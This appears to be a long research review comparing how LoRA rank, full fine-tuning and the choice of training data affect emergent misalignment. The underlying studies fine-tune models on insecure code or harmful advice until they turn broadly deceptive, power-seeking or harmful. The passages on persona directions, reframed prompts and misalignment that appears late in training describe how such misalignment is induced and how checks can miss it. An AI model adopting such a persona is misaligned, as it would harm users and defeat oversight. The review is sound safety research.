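Only LoRA training on insecure code stands out for its match with the persona direction. But the comparison favours LoRA, because Drake and Eberstadt derived that direction from models already misaligned by LoRA training. Some of the match may arise only because LoRA runs on the same data resemble each other.

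Even at a concentration of 3.7 times chance, most of the update can be unrelated to the persona. In the instruct model, the average shift in activations after rank-32 training had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the persona direction, so that direction accounted for only about 1% of the shift's squared length. A small component can still have a large effect on behaviour, but it is hard to describe the whole LoRA update as an amplified persona.

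Full fine-tuning moved the activations slightly away from the persona, with a cosine similarity of about −0.10. To test whether it had amplified the persona early on and then hidden the effect under later changes, Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest directions of the full update and measured the resulting shift. The cosine similarity was about −0.12 with one direction and about −0.08 with 32, and it was negative at every rank they tested, whereas a rank-32 LoRA update gave +0.14. They also tested the model at eight points during full fine-tuning, and the broad misalignment rate never rose above 0.75%. It therefore seems unlikely that full fine-tuning amplified the persona and then hid the effect.

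But the movement away from the persona doesn't show that the fully fine-tuned model learned a specialised skill instead. Across four seeds, the average cosine similarity was −0.073 after training on insecure code and −0.065 after training on secure code, so full fine-tuning seems to move this model away from the persona whichever code it learns from. There is also little sign of the skill itself. At the end of the tracked run, the rate of insecure code was 10.8% after training on insecure code and 9.7% after training on secure code. A judge's average security score, where higher is safer, was 32.0 and 37.2 respectively. A simpler possible explanation is that the fully fine-tuned model learned little of what made the insecure examples harmful.

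Another of their experiments counts against a broad version of Cundy's hypothesis. Rank is only one way to constrain training. Drake and Eberstadt also ran full fine-tuning with a penalty on the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones:

total loss = training loss + λ × (distance from the original weights)²

A larger λ forces a smaller change. As λ rose from zero to 0.01, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, so the penalty left the model too little room to learn the task. Misalignment stayed between 0.12% and 1.12%, though it should have risen sharply if any tight constraint pushed a model towards the persona. They conclude that the shape of a low-rank update matters and its size does not, but this test used a single seed.

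### Reframed prompts and a blocked direction

Drake and Eberstadt also intervened in training, which gives better evidence of cause than measuring a direction. In one experiment, they kept the insecure answers and the rank-32 LoRA method but added text to the training prompts saying that the user had requested the code for a legitimate security exercise. In that context, insecure code no longer implies a bad character, so the persona should no longer help to predict it. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75% (38 of 800 answers) to 0% in the instruct model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. Movement along the persona direction also fell close to zero.

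The result fits the hypothesis, but it also fits other explanations. When the reframed model wrote code, the code was insecure less often, 9.7% against 27.8%, so the model may have avoided broad misalignment partly by learning less of the harmful behaviour. It could still write code, and the share of its answers that were coherent code rose from 65% to 87%. More importantly for developers, both runs trained the same number of parameters with the same low-rank method, yet one set of prompts gave a broad change and the other gave almost none.

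In a second experiment, Drake and Eberstadt targeted the persona more directly by removing the persona direction from the activations in a band of late layers during LoRA training, but not during testing. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction during training. The rate of insecure code was 8.0%, compared with 10.4% in the random control, so the model kept most of the narrow behaviour. This is probably their best evidence that low-rank training uses the persona, but it comes from one seed, and a similar intervention made misalignment worse in a smaller model that they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

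### Other models and the limits of elimination

Drake and Eberstadt reached part of their causal account by elimination. They ruled out the size of the update and a temporary misaligned phase during training, and they found that more explicitly harmful training answers didn't always lead to more misalignment. That left the combination of the training method's capacity and how far the task lies from broad misalignment inside the model. On this account, low-rank training on a distant task makes the model adopt the persona, while full fine-tuning teaches it the task directly. If the task lies close to broad misalignment, any method can cause a broad change.

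The weak point in Drake and Eberstadt's account is how it measures distance from broad misalignment. Their direct measure barely separated insecure code from bad medical advice, so they rely on the loss slopes instead. Without an independent measure, one can explain almost any exception by assuming a different distance. For example, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that insecure code does misalign GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt, who describe that training as full fine-tuning, treat this result as the strongest apparent counterexample. They hypothesize that code lies closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5, but they can't measure this.

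Some of the GPT results may not come from full fine-tuning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's fine-tuning service for outside developers as full-weight, and reports that training on insecure code made GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 less aligned. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, an online list of research questions, states that OpenAI's method is unknown but certainly parameter-efficient, which would make it a restricted method like LoRA. If that is right, GPT results obtained through this service are not counterexamples.

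Low rank is not sufficient to cause a broad change of character. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained twelve open models on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA, and only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became consistently misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt saw a similar pattern in Gemma-2-27B. It wrote insecure code about twice as often after the training, but its broad misalignment rate was only 1.7%, against 0.5% in the comparison, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.055). The model learned the narrow behaviour with little or no broad change, which should have been difficult if low rank left too little room to learn the narrow behaviour alone.

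Training with fewer restrictions can produce more misalignment when the data is openly harmful. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with seven to nine billion weights in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, and found that misalignment rose with LoRA rank. It reached 17% to 37% with full fine-tuning on misinformation or risky financial advice. They also tracked how each model's activations moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. The shifts from LoRA and full fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 on the two harmful datasets, so both methods moved these models in nearly the same direction, unlike in Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment.

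As with forgetting, a fair test should compare ranks at equal levels of learning. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) provide such a test in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* They trained models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured the rate of unsafe advice on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. After a standard statistical transformation of both rates, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a straight line. A steeper line means unsafe advice on the other subject rises faster as the model learns the trained behaviour.

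If limited capacity favoured broad changes, low-rank training should have produced more unsafe advice on other subjects than full fine-tuning did, for the same amount on the trained subject. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slope relating these two amounts differed by at most 0.13 between LoRA and full fine-tuning across the five other subjects. The choice of layers made a larger difference when Mukherjee and colleagues trained on medical questions and tested on home repairs. The slope was 0.63 when they trained only the bottom three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the top three. Their data were openly harmful and their model was smaller than Drake and Eberstadt's, so a 32-billion-weight model trained on hidden code flaws may still behave as Cundy proposed. For unsafe advice, though, low rank neither confined the change nor broadened it much once the amount of learning was the same.

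## The case that the training data matters more than the parameter budget

A parameter budget is the amount of a model that the developer allows training to change, whether set by a rank, a layer or a mask. The third view is that no budget is safe in itself, because spillover depends mainly on what the examples teach and how far the model's behaviour has to move to fit them. If so, spillover should vary a lot across datasets, even with a fixed budget. Ma and colleagues' sycophancy results appear to fit this prediction. With the same recipe and rank, Llama became harder to correct on true-or-false claims and easier to correct on questions about obscure people and places.

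### Four harmful datasets under full fine-tuning

In a more direct test, Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and on three sets of harmful advice, about health, money and extreme sports. They also had samples of the training answers rated for how openly harmful they were. The misalignment rates are averages over the base and instruct models.

| Training data | Rated harmfulness | Broad misalignment rate |
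|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Every weight could change in all of these runs, yet the rate ranged from one answer in 1,600 to more than one in five. By comparison, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA on insecure code raised the instruct model's rate by about three points. Training on good medical advice led to a rate of only about 1%, so training on health questions alone doesn't explain the higher rates.

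These results suggest that a dataset's rated harmfulness doesn't determine how far misalignment spreads. Insecure code has both the lowest rating and the lowest rate of misalignment, but among the three advice datasets, higher ratings go with lower rates. The most openly harmful dataset produced less than a third as much misalignment as bad medical advice. This is only weak evidence that milder harm spreads further, because three items fall in reverse order by chance one time in six and each result comes from a single training run.

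Incorrect code also seems to cause emergent misalignment less readily than incorrect advice in GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect examples. Emergent misalignment occurred when about 25% of the health advice was incorrect, whereas about 75% of the code had to be incorrect.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the differences to "representational distance", which is how close a model gets to broad misalignment just by learning the task. In their account, training on bad medical advice brings the model close, but training on insecure code doesn't.

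The evidence for this is thin. On the direct measure of distance, the difference between medical advice and code had a confidence interval of 0.0002 to 0.036, so it could be almost zero. The financial and sports datasets had no such measurement because they lack harmless counterparts to compare with. The loss slopes along the persona direction put all four datasets in the right order, but they come from models that have already finished training, so a developer would have to run the risky fine-tuning before getting the warning.

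### A limit on the size of the update

A budget can also limit how far the weights move instead of how many of them move. Drake and Eberstadt trained on insecure code with a penalty on distance from the original weights. The penalty eliminated insecure code from the model's answers and left broad misalignment at about 1% or less. The misalignment rate rose slightly, but this may not mean much, because only coherent answers can count as misaligned, and the share of coherent answers also rose, from 59% to 99%.

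But there was almost no broad misalignment to remove, so the experiment can't show whether keeping the weights close to the original would contain a broad change. Training on bad medical advice with the same penalty would answer that question, but Drake and Eberstadt used the penalty only when training on insecure code.

### Insecure code and GPT-4o

The same dataset can also affect models differently. Full fine-tuning on insecure code left Qwen2.5-32B almost unaffected, but the same data misaligned GPT-4o, reportedly also with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that code lies closer to broad misalignment inside GPT-4o than inside Qwen2.5-32B. This remains a hypothesis because outsiders can't examine GPT-4o's activations.

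*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* also reports that the alignment scores of two very large Qwen models, measured on 240 answers from each, fell after rank-32 LoRA training on insecure code. The scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fell too. If the GPT training was full-weight, neither method reliably prevents the effect. But the experimenters didn't train any model both ways, so the results can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

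The spillover therefore depends on both the dataset and what the model already associates with that data.

### What makes harmful training spread

Most studies of emergent misalignment vary the subject of the training examples. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also varied the task. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), and wrote 4,100 training prompts with harmful answers for each of the twelve combinations. They trained LoRA updates on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and tested each model on all twelve combinations and on 240 prompts covering 29 other topics.

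Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its subject. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring, for example, would be a greater risk as a finance tutor than as a summariser of medical notes. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell a user what to do. A developer who looks for spillover only within the training subject could easily miss most of it.

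The researchers then repeated the experiment in an artificial language, using a small model trained from scratch. Each task had two valid answer rules, which they labelled "aligned" and "misaligned". Switching the model to the "misaligned" rule on one task and subject again affected similar tasks more than similar subjects. Neither rule is harmful, so at least part of this pattern probably comes from how models generalise rather than from evil characters. In a related test with six tasks, the switch spread further when the model had learned the task well beforehand.

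The effects of corrective data also spread beyond the examples used in training. Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned models on good answers from a single combination, and broad misalignment fell to nearly zero in most cases, even when the good answers came from a different task. Wang and colleagues similarly restored alignment in a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found no clear evidence that changing the training schedule can teach the narrow behaviour without the broad one. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with LoRA, using several schedules that lowered the learning rate smoothly, restarted it or cycled it up and down. They then looked for a run that had learned the training data at least as well as another while staying better aligned. The few advantages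 they found shrank as they added evaluation questions, which is what sampling noise would produce. In most of their combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose as the training loss fell, so a run that looks safer may just have learned less.

Zhang and colleagues also examined how much the original model matters. They recorded its activations on evaluation questions before any harmful training, then used them to predict how harmless its answer to each question would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation. So the original model partly determines which questions will get harmful answers, but much of the variation remains for the training data and other causes to explain.

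The format of the data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the internal features that control emergent misalignment. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably misalign a model, but fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and responses made from the same content did.

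This could be because people wrote the documents or because the documents weren't answers to requests. Zhang and colleagues' results point towards the second explanation. They trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a public forum, and the models became broadly misaligned, so human authorship doesn't protect a model. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some, so the harmful content can't be the whole cause.

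### Forgetting and the distance that behaviour moves

If the size of the behavioural change is what matters, it should predict damage better than the size of the weight change does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this for forgetting by comparing two ways to train a model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely.

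They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, with dozens of settings for each method, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the old abilities much better. In both cases they compared ways of training on the same task, so the subject matter doesn't explain the difference.

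To find out why, they took a small image network that could already label digits and recognise clothing, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. For an image of an even digit, any even answer counted as correct, so the network could reach a perfect score in many ways.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. For example, suppose any even digit is a correct answer for an image of a 4, and the network starts with probabilities of 0.6 for "4", 0.2 for "8" and 0.2 for "7". The closest perfect solution drops "7" and keeps the other two in proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old is then log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. Training on a supervised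 dataset that always labels the image "8" could also produce a perfect score, but with a KL divergence of log(1/0.2), or about 1.61.

They then tested which measurements predicted forgetting, using R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains.

| Measure of change in the image network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned model first | 0.93 |
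| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

A developer can measure the KL divergence on inputs from the new task, without deciding which old abilities to check. In the language models, its R² with forgetting was 0.71. An intervention gives stronger evidence than these correlations. The researchers calculated the perfect labels that would move the image network least and used them for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, though the researchers changed only the labels and left every weight trainable.

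*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. Across several models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance was 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. The paper estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation. But some models diverged more and forgot less, so KL divergence alone doesn't seem to determine how much a model forgets.

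These experiments also don't show that rank is irrelevant. Shenfeld and colleagues' methods all produced full-rank updates, so they couldn't compare those with low-rank ones. They also measured lost abilities rather than changes in character, which may behave differently. Askin and colleagues tested a method in which a student model writes its own answers to harmless prompts and a misaligned teacher only scores the words. The student inherited more misalignment this way than by imitating the teacher's answers. So training a model on its own outputs, which can protect its old abilities, doesn't protect its character when the feedback comes from a bad source.

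### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also appears to change few weights, but this may not be evidence for parameter masks, because it happened in models whose developers had left every weight trainable. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after this kind of training. Across seven algorithms, including preference training, only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed, compared with 85% to 94% after supervised fine-tuning.

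The changed weights were spread through nearly all the matrices, and the updates had more than 99% of the maximum rank. A sparse update therefore differs from a LoRA update, which typically changes almost every weight but only along a few directions.

The training data seems to account for much of the sparsity in weight changes. When a model learned to imitate its own correct answers, about 90% of its weights stayed the same, even though this was supervised training. When preference training used examples unlike the model's own outputs, only about 7% of the weights stayed the same. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities made little difference (69.8% of weights were unchanged with it and 68.8% without).

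Much of the sparsity is also a rounding effect. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format can't register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008, and most steps in reinforcement learning are much smaller. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small steps can add up, but many never add up to enough to change the bfloat16 weight. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit numbers, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared.

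*The Path Not Taken* (2025) partly defends the original finding. According to the paper, reinforcement learning does make only tiny changes to some weights, but rounding makes this tendency look stronger than it is. Even so, an "unchanged" weight in these experiments is one that moved too little to register, not one that the developer froze.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues also ran an experiment much closer to a real mask. They trained a model fully, noted which weights had changed, and then trained the original model again with all other weights frozen. With preference training, 94% of the weights in the two resulting models matched at their usual tolerance, and all of them matched at a tolerance of 0.0001. The masked model did slightly better on the tests. The result is promising for efficiency, but it suggests that the mask would be a poor safeguard, because a nearly identical model should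 have nearly all the same spillover.

A mask chosen for one purpose may also overlap with the weights that training for another purpose would change. When the researchers varied the data, algorithm and random seed together between two runs, 59% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 23% expected by chance. A small share of weights can also support a large change in behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, differs from its base model in only 14% of its weights.

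Sparsity therefore looks more like a result of a small behavioural change than a cause of safety. Training on examples close to a model's own outputs tends to leave most weights nearly unchanged. Freezing most weights and then training on unfamiliar or harmful examples doesn't reproduce those conditions. Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning. Their updates may not have been sparse, but we can't safely assume that sparse updates would have prevented the misalignment.

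### Whether data and budget can be judged separately

A defender of restricting the parameter budget can reply that data and budget interact, so it makes little sense to ask which matters more. This seems right, because even the direction of the budget's effect may depend on the data. Training more parameters was associated with less misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiments, but with more in Nghiem and colleagues' experiments on openly harmful data.

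The effect of blocking the persona direction may also depend on the training data. Removing that direction during LoRA training on insecure code reduced misalignment. But when Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on bad medical advice and pushed its activations away from the persona, misalignment at test time rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds. When they used random directions instead, misalignment was 15.5% to 19.4%. They think the model learned to compensate for the push and kept compensating after the push was removed. The experiments also differed in model size, training method and form of intervention, so the data may not be the only reason for the opposite results.

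The interaction also weakens the claim that data matters more. The 21-point range across the four datasets comes partly from comparing code with advice. A developer who wants a less sycophantic model can't switch to unrelated data, so the parameter budget may be one of the few things left to choose. But the developer can often change the examples without changing the goal, such as by choosing answers closer to the model's own or by adding context that explains the behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt did the latter when they presented insecure code as a security exercise.

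A fair comparison would train one model on several datasets at several parameter budgets and compare runs that had learned equally well. Drake and Eberstadt come close, but they didn't use LoRA to train their 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice. Their account predicts that this would make the model broadly misaligned, as full fine-tuning did. If it didn't, training fewer parameters would have confined a change that full fine-tuning spread widely.

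## How misalignment outside the training task changes with LoRA rank

Rank is the easiest part of a parameter budget to vary, because a developer can change it without changing the model, the data or the layers. Experiments don't consistently support either of two predictions about how rank affects broad misalignment, and the two largest contradict each other. If training fewer parameters protects a model's character, misalignment should be lowest at rank one and rise with rank. If it pushes the model towards a general persona, misalignment should be worst at low or intermediate ranks.

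Those two used insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, compared rank 1 with rank 32 on risky financial advice.

| Study | Model | Training data | Ranks | Seeds | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Insecure code | 18 ranks, 2 to 512 | 3 | Peak of about 2% near rank 50 |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B | Insecure code | 1, 8, 32, 64 | 1 | 10.4%, 7.4%, 5.1%, 1.3% |
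| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | Insecure code | Same | 1 | About 2% or less at every rank |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B, instruct | Insecure code | 32 and full | 4 | 3.41% and 0.34% |
| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Risky financial advice | 1 and 32 | Not reported | Misaligned at both ranks |

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Turner, Soligo and others in which a single rank-one adapter was enough to produce emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues copied their rank-one set-up from Turner's. Training at rank one therefore doesn't reliably prevent emergent misalignment, but this finding doesn't show whether rank one is better or worse than a higher rank.

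### Two curves for insecure code

The larger set of runs comes from *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* Cundy trained 54 models, three at each of 18 ranks, using Betley and colleagues' code and data. As the rank rose, the models got steadily better at predicting unseen examples of insecure code. Misalignment was low at the lowest ranks, peaked near rank 50 and fell at higher ranks.

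The peak is a weak result, though, because it was only about 2% high and most of it came from two of the eight questions, one about the model's wish and one about making money quickly. If those two questions supplied all the misaligned answers, they would have averaged about 8% misalignment. A change in the answers to one question could therefore move the peak. Some of the other questions showed different patterns, and misalignment was still statistically significant at high ranks. Cundy points out that this shouldn't happen if restriction is the only cause.

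Cundy also stored the model weights in 4-bit form for only the top five ranks, from 208 to 512, so that these models would fit into memory. This rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. The rounding can't explain why misalignment rose between ranks 2 and 50, but it could have affected the results at the top five ranks.

Drake and Eberstadt trained one model at each of four ranks and collected 800 answers from each. Misalignment fell with each increase in rank. The 95% confidence interval for the misalignment rate is roughly 8.4% to 12.7% at rank 1 and 0.7% to 2.3% at rank 64, so random variation in the sampled answers can't explain the drop.

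However, those intervals don't account for variation between training runs. At rank 32, the misalignment rate was 5.1% in this experiment, 4.75% in the experiment with reframed prompts, and 3.41% in the main comparison over four seeds. The 2.3-point gap between ranks 8 and 32 could easily be due to this variation. The nine-point gap between ranks 1 and 64 is harder to explain that way, but nobody has replicated it.

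The two studies disagree about the direction of the trend as well as the location of the peak. Between ranks 8 and 48, Cundy's average rose while Drake and Eberstadt's rate fell. Rank 64 is close to the worst rank in Cundy's results and the best in Drake and Eberstadt's. A developer who wanted to avoid broad misalignment would therefore have reason to raise the rank from 8 to 64 based on Drake and Eberstadt's results, but not based on Cundy's.

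Some of the difference may come from the models and prompts. Cundy used the code version of Qwen2.5, and Drake and Eberstadt used the general one. Drake and Eberstadt also trained and tested with plain text instead of the usual chat format. When they used the chat format at rank 32, the misalignment rate was 2.1%, against 4.8% with plain text. The chat format might explain Cundy's lower rates, since he followed the original chat-based recipe, but it doesn't explain the different shape of his curve.

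The data matters here too, since Nghiem and colleagues' openly harmful data produced the rise with rank that the protective view predicts.

Full fine-tuning doesn't seem to be just LoRA at a very high rank, even though its 0.34% continues the decline in Drake and Eberstadt's curve. The cosine similarity between the change in activations and the persona direction fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64, and was −0.10 under full fine-tuning.

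### Broad misalignment relative to the coding flaw

A low misalignment rate is less reassuring if the model also failed to learn the task, so Drake and Eberstadt also measured how often each model wrote insecure code, the behaviour in the training data. Dividing the misalignment rate by the insecure-code rate gives a rough measure of how much unwanted change came with each unit of intended change.

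| Rank | Broad misalignment | Insecure code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% | 7.4 |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% | 2.3 |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% | 3.6 |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% | 0.24 |

The ratio of misaligned answers to insecure code is about 31 times as high at rank 1 as at rank 64. The rank-64 model wrote insecure code more often than the rank-1 model but gave fewer misaligned answers, so it had not simply learned less of everything. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a higher rank helped the model learn the narrow behaviour without the broad one.

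But the narrow rate is too noisy for the exact ratios to be reliable. It went up, down and up again across the four ranks, and was the same at ranks 1 and 32. The rank-1 rate was only 1.4%, so if the true rate were 1.4 points higher, the ratio would be half as large. The rate can also vary widely for reasons unrelated to insecure training data. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a model on secure code, its rate of insecure code ranged from 1.1% to 17.2% across eight checkpoints.

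The narrow rate may also partly reflect how often a model writes code. Higher-rank models answered more of the questions with code, so they had more chances to write something insecure. Giving every model the same coding tasks and counting flaws only in working answers would be a better measure.

Most of the difference in the ratio doesn't depend on the narrow rate, though. The broad rate fell by a factor of eight, so the ratio would have fallen eightfold even if the narrow rate had been the same at every rank. The narrow rate rose by a factor of about four, which adds only weak evidence that the rank-64 model learned the task at least as well.

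### Rank one and rank 32 on financial advice

Rao and colleagues tested whether a model that becomes misaligned can recover and then become misaligned again. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also tried the reverse order. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions.

The rank-1 and rank-32 models both became misaligned when first trained on risky advice, and both recovered after only about 40 examples of safe advice. Surprisingly, training them on risky advice again in a third stage had little effect. The safe advice seemed to have made them resistant to further misalignment.

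This resistance depended on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, models that had recovered could become misaligned again. They conclude that emergent misalignment exists but that earlier demonstrations may overstate how robust it is. They also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that a sudden turn in the LoRA weights marks the start of misalignment.

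These doubts matter for the rank experiments because the effects are small. If answer length can decide whether a model appears to resist misalignment, something superficial could also explain a difference of a few points between ranks. Insecure code has no obvious length problem, but it has a similar one because models trained on it often answer ordinary questions with code.

The experiment shows that misalignment can happen at both rank 1 and rank 32, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rank. The rank-1 model had a single adapter, a learning rate of 0.00002 and an α of 256. The rank-32 model had adapters throughout, a learning rate of 0.00001 and an α of 64. The standard LoRA formula gives a multiplier α/r of 256 for the rank-1 model and 2 for the rank-32 model. Any difference between the two models could come from the rank, the learning rate, the multiplier or the number of adapters.

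### Learning rate and α

Drake and Eberstadt used rank-stabilised LoRA, which multiplies the update by α/√r instead of α/r. They set α to 64 for their rank-32 models but don't give a separate value for the rank experiment. If α stayed at 64, the multiplier fell from 64 at rank 1 to 8 at rank 64. If they kept α at twice the rank, the multiplier rose from 2 at rank 1 to 16 at rank 64.

The first of these seems more likely, since Drake and Eberstadt describe the rank as the only thing that varied. In that case, the rank-one model could have become more misaligned because its larger multiplier moved it further. But a smaller multiplier at higher ranks may still be fair, because a high-rank update adds together more directions and the square root is meant to keep the total effect about the same.

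Drake and Eberstadt report that activations changed by 88 units at rank 1 and 154 under full fine-tuning, and their other figures imply a change of about 79 at rank 32. This suggests that training had a similar total effect at ranks 1 and 32, yet the misalignment rate was twice as high at rank 1. Full fine-tuning changed activations the most and produced almost no misalignment. The size of the change therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

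The learning rate is a separate problem when comparing ranks, because the best setting for one rank may be too high or too low for another. Changing it can also affect misalignment much more than task performance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, GPT-4o trained on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, but the alignment gap between it and a model trained on secure code shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a ten-point scale.

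Drake and Eberstadt varied the learning rate for full fine-tuning but not for each LoRA rank, so rank 1 might look better, or rank 64 worse, at a different learning rate.

### Unequal learning of the task

Models at different ranks also learn the task at different speeds. In Cundy's experiment, higher-rank models predicted insecure code better. Weaker learning could explain why misalignment was low at the lowest ranks, since a model that has barely learned from the data may not have changed much in any way. It can't explain the fall in misalignment after rank 50, because those models had learned the task best.

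Matching models on their final task scores would help but might not be enough. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tracked misalignment during training and found that it often appeared only after a model had learned most of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, a very large open model, had made 93.3% of its final progress on insecure code by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment. By the end, it was badly misaligned. Two models with nearly the same task score can therefore have very different misalignment rates if one trained for longer.

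Training every model for the same number of steps can therefore distort comparisons between ranks. If a rank-one model with a large multiplier learns the task early, it spends more of the run in the period when misalignment grows. A slower model may look safer at the end because it hasn't reached the same stage.

The experimenters treated a checkpoint as safe if it wasn't statistically distinguishable from a model trained on secure code, so a small amount of misalignment could pass that test. The delay depended on the data. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after only 38.6% of the training progress on average, and no model reached 90% of its task performance before misalignment appeared.

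### Answers in code and the choice of denominator

Answers written in code can also distort a comparison between ranks. Suppose a model gives 80 answers in prose and 20 in code, and five of the prose answers are misaligned. Its misalignment rate is 5% over all answers and 6.25% over prose answers. If further training makes it write 80 of the 100 answers in code but leaves its prose unchanged, the rate over all answers will fall to about 1.25%, although the model's character hasn't improved.

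Measuring misaligned answers as a share of coherent ones, as Betley and colleagues did, can make the problem better or worse. If the judge rates code answers incoherent, they drop out and the rate depends on the remaining prose answers. If the judge rates them coherent, they dilute the rate as before. Cundy noticed that models with a lower loss wrote more answers as code, and that these answers tended to get lower coherence scores. He didn't correct for this, so his high-rank results may rest on a smaller and less typical set of answers.

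Drake and Eberstadt handled the problem better, because they also reported misalignment among coherent prose answers only.

| Rank | Share of all answers | Share of coherent answers | Share of coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 3.1% |

The middle column is calculated from the overall rates and the share of coherent answers, which rose from 79% at rank 1 to 93% at rank 64. Misalignment falls with rank whichever denominator one uses, but it falls by a factor of eight among all answers and only a factor of five among coherent prose. Some of the apparent improvement therefore probably comes from models that switched to code.

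The prose figures for rank 64 are also hard to reconcile with the overall misalignment rate. Drake and Eberstadt write that the share of prose answers fell from about 80% to 12% across the ranks. Twelve percent of 800 answers is 96, and a 3.1% misalignment rate among those gives three misaligned answers, but the overall rate implies about ten. Either most of the misaligned answers at rank 64 weren't prose, or the 12% describes a different model, such as a fully fine-tuned one. If the prose rate comes from three answers out of 96, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 9%, and the difference between ranks 32 and 64 could be due to chance.

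### What the eight questions can miss

The eight standard questions are a narrow test of character, and Betley and colleagues chose them after seeing which answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* notes that misalignment in the original study was about 20% on these questions and 6% on a larger, preregistered set of 48. In that paper's repeat of the test on GPT-4o, training on insecure code lowered the average alignment score by 32.1 points on the question about the model's wish but only 2.1 points on the question about a user's husband.

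Domingues and colleagues built a broader test called EMERGE, which contains 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets with rank-32 LoRA and one seed, and excluded test items from the same subject area as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

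Dividing the change by the largest possible increase makes behaviours with different starting rates easier to compare. For example, if a model discriminated in 40% of its answers before training and 50.8% afterwards, the shift would be 10.8/60, or 0.18.

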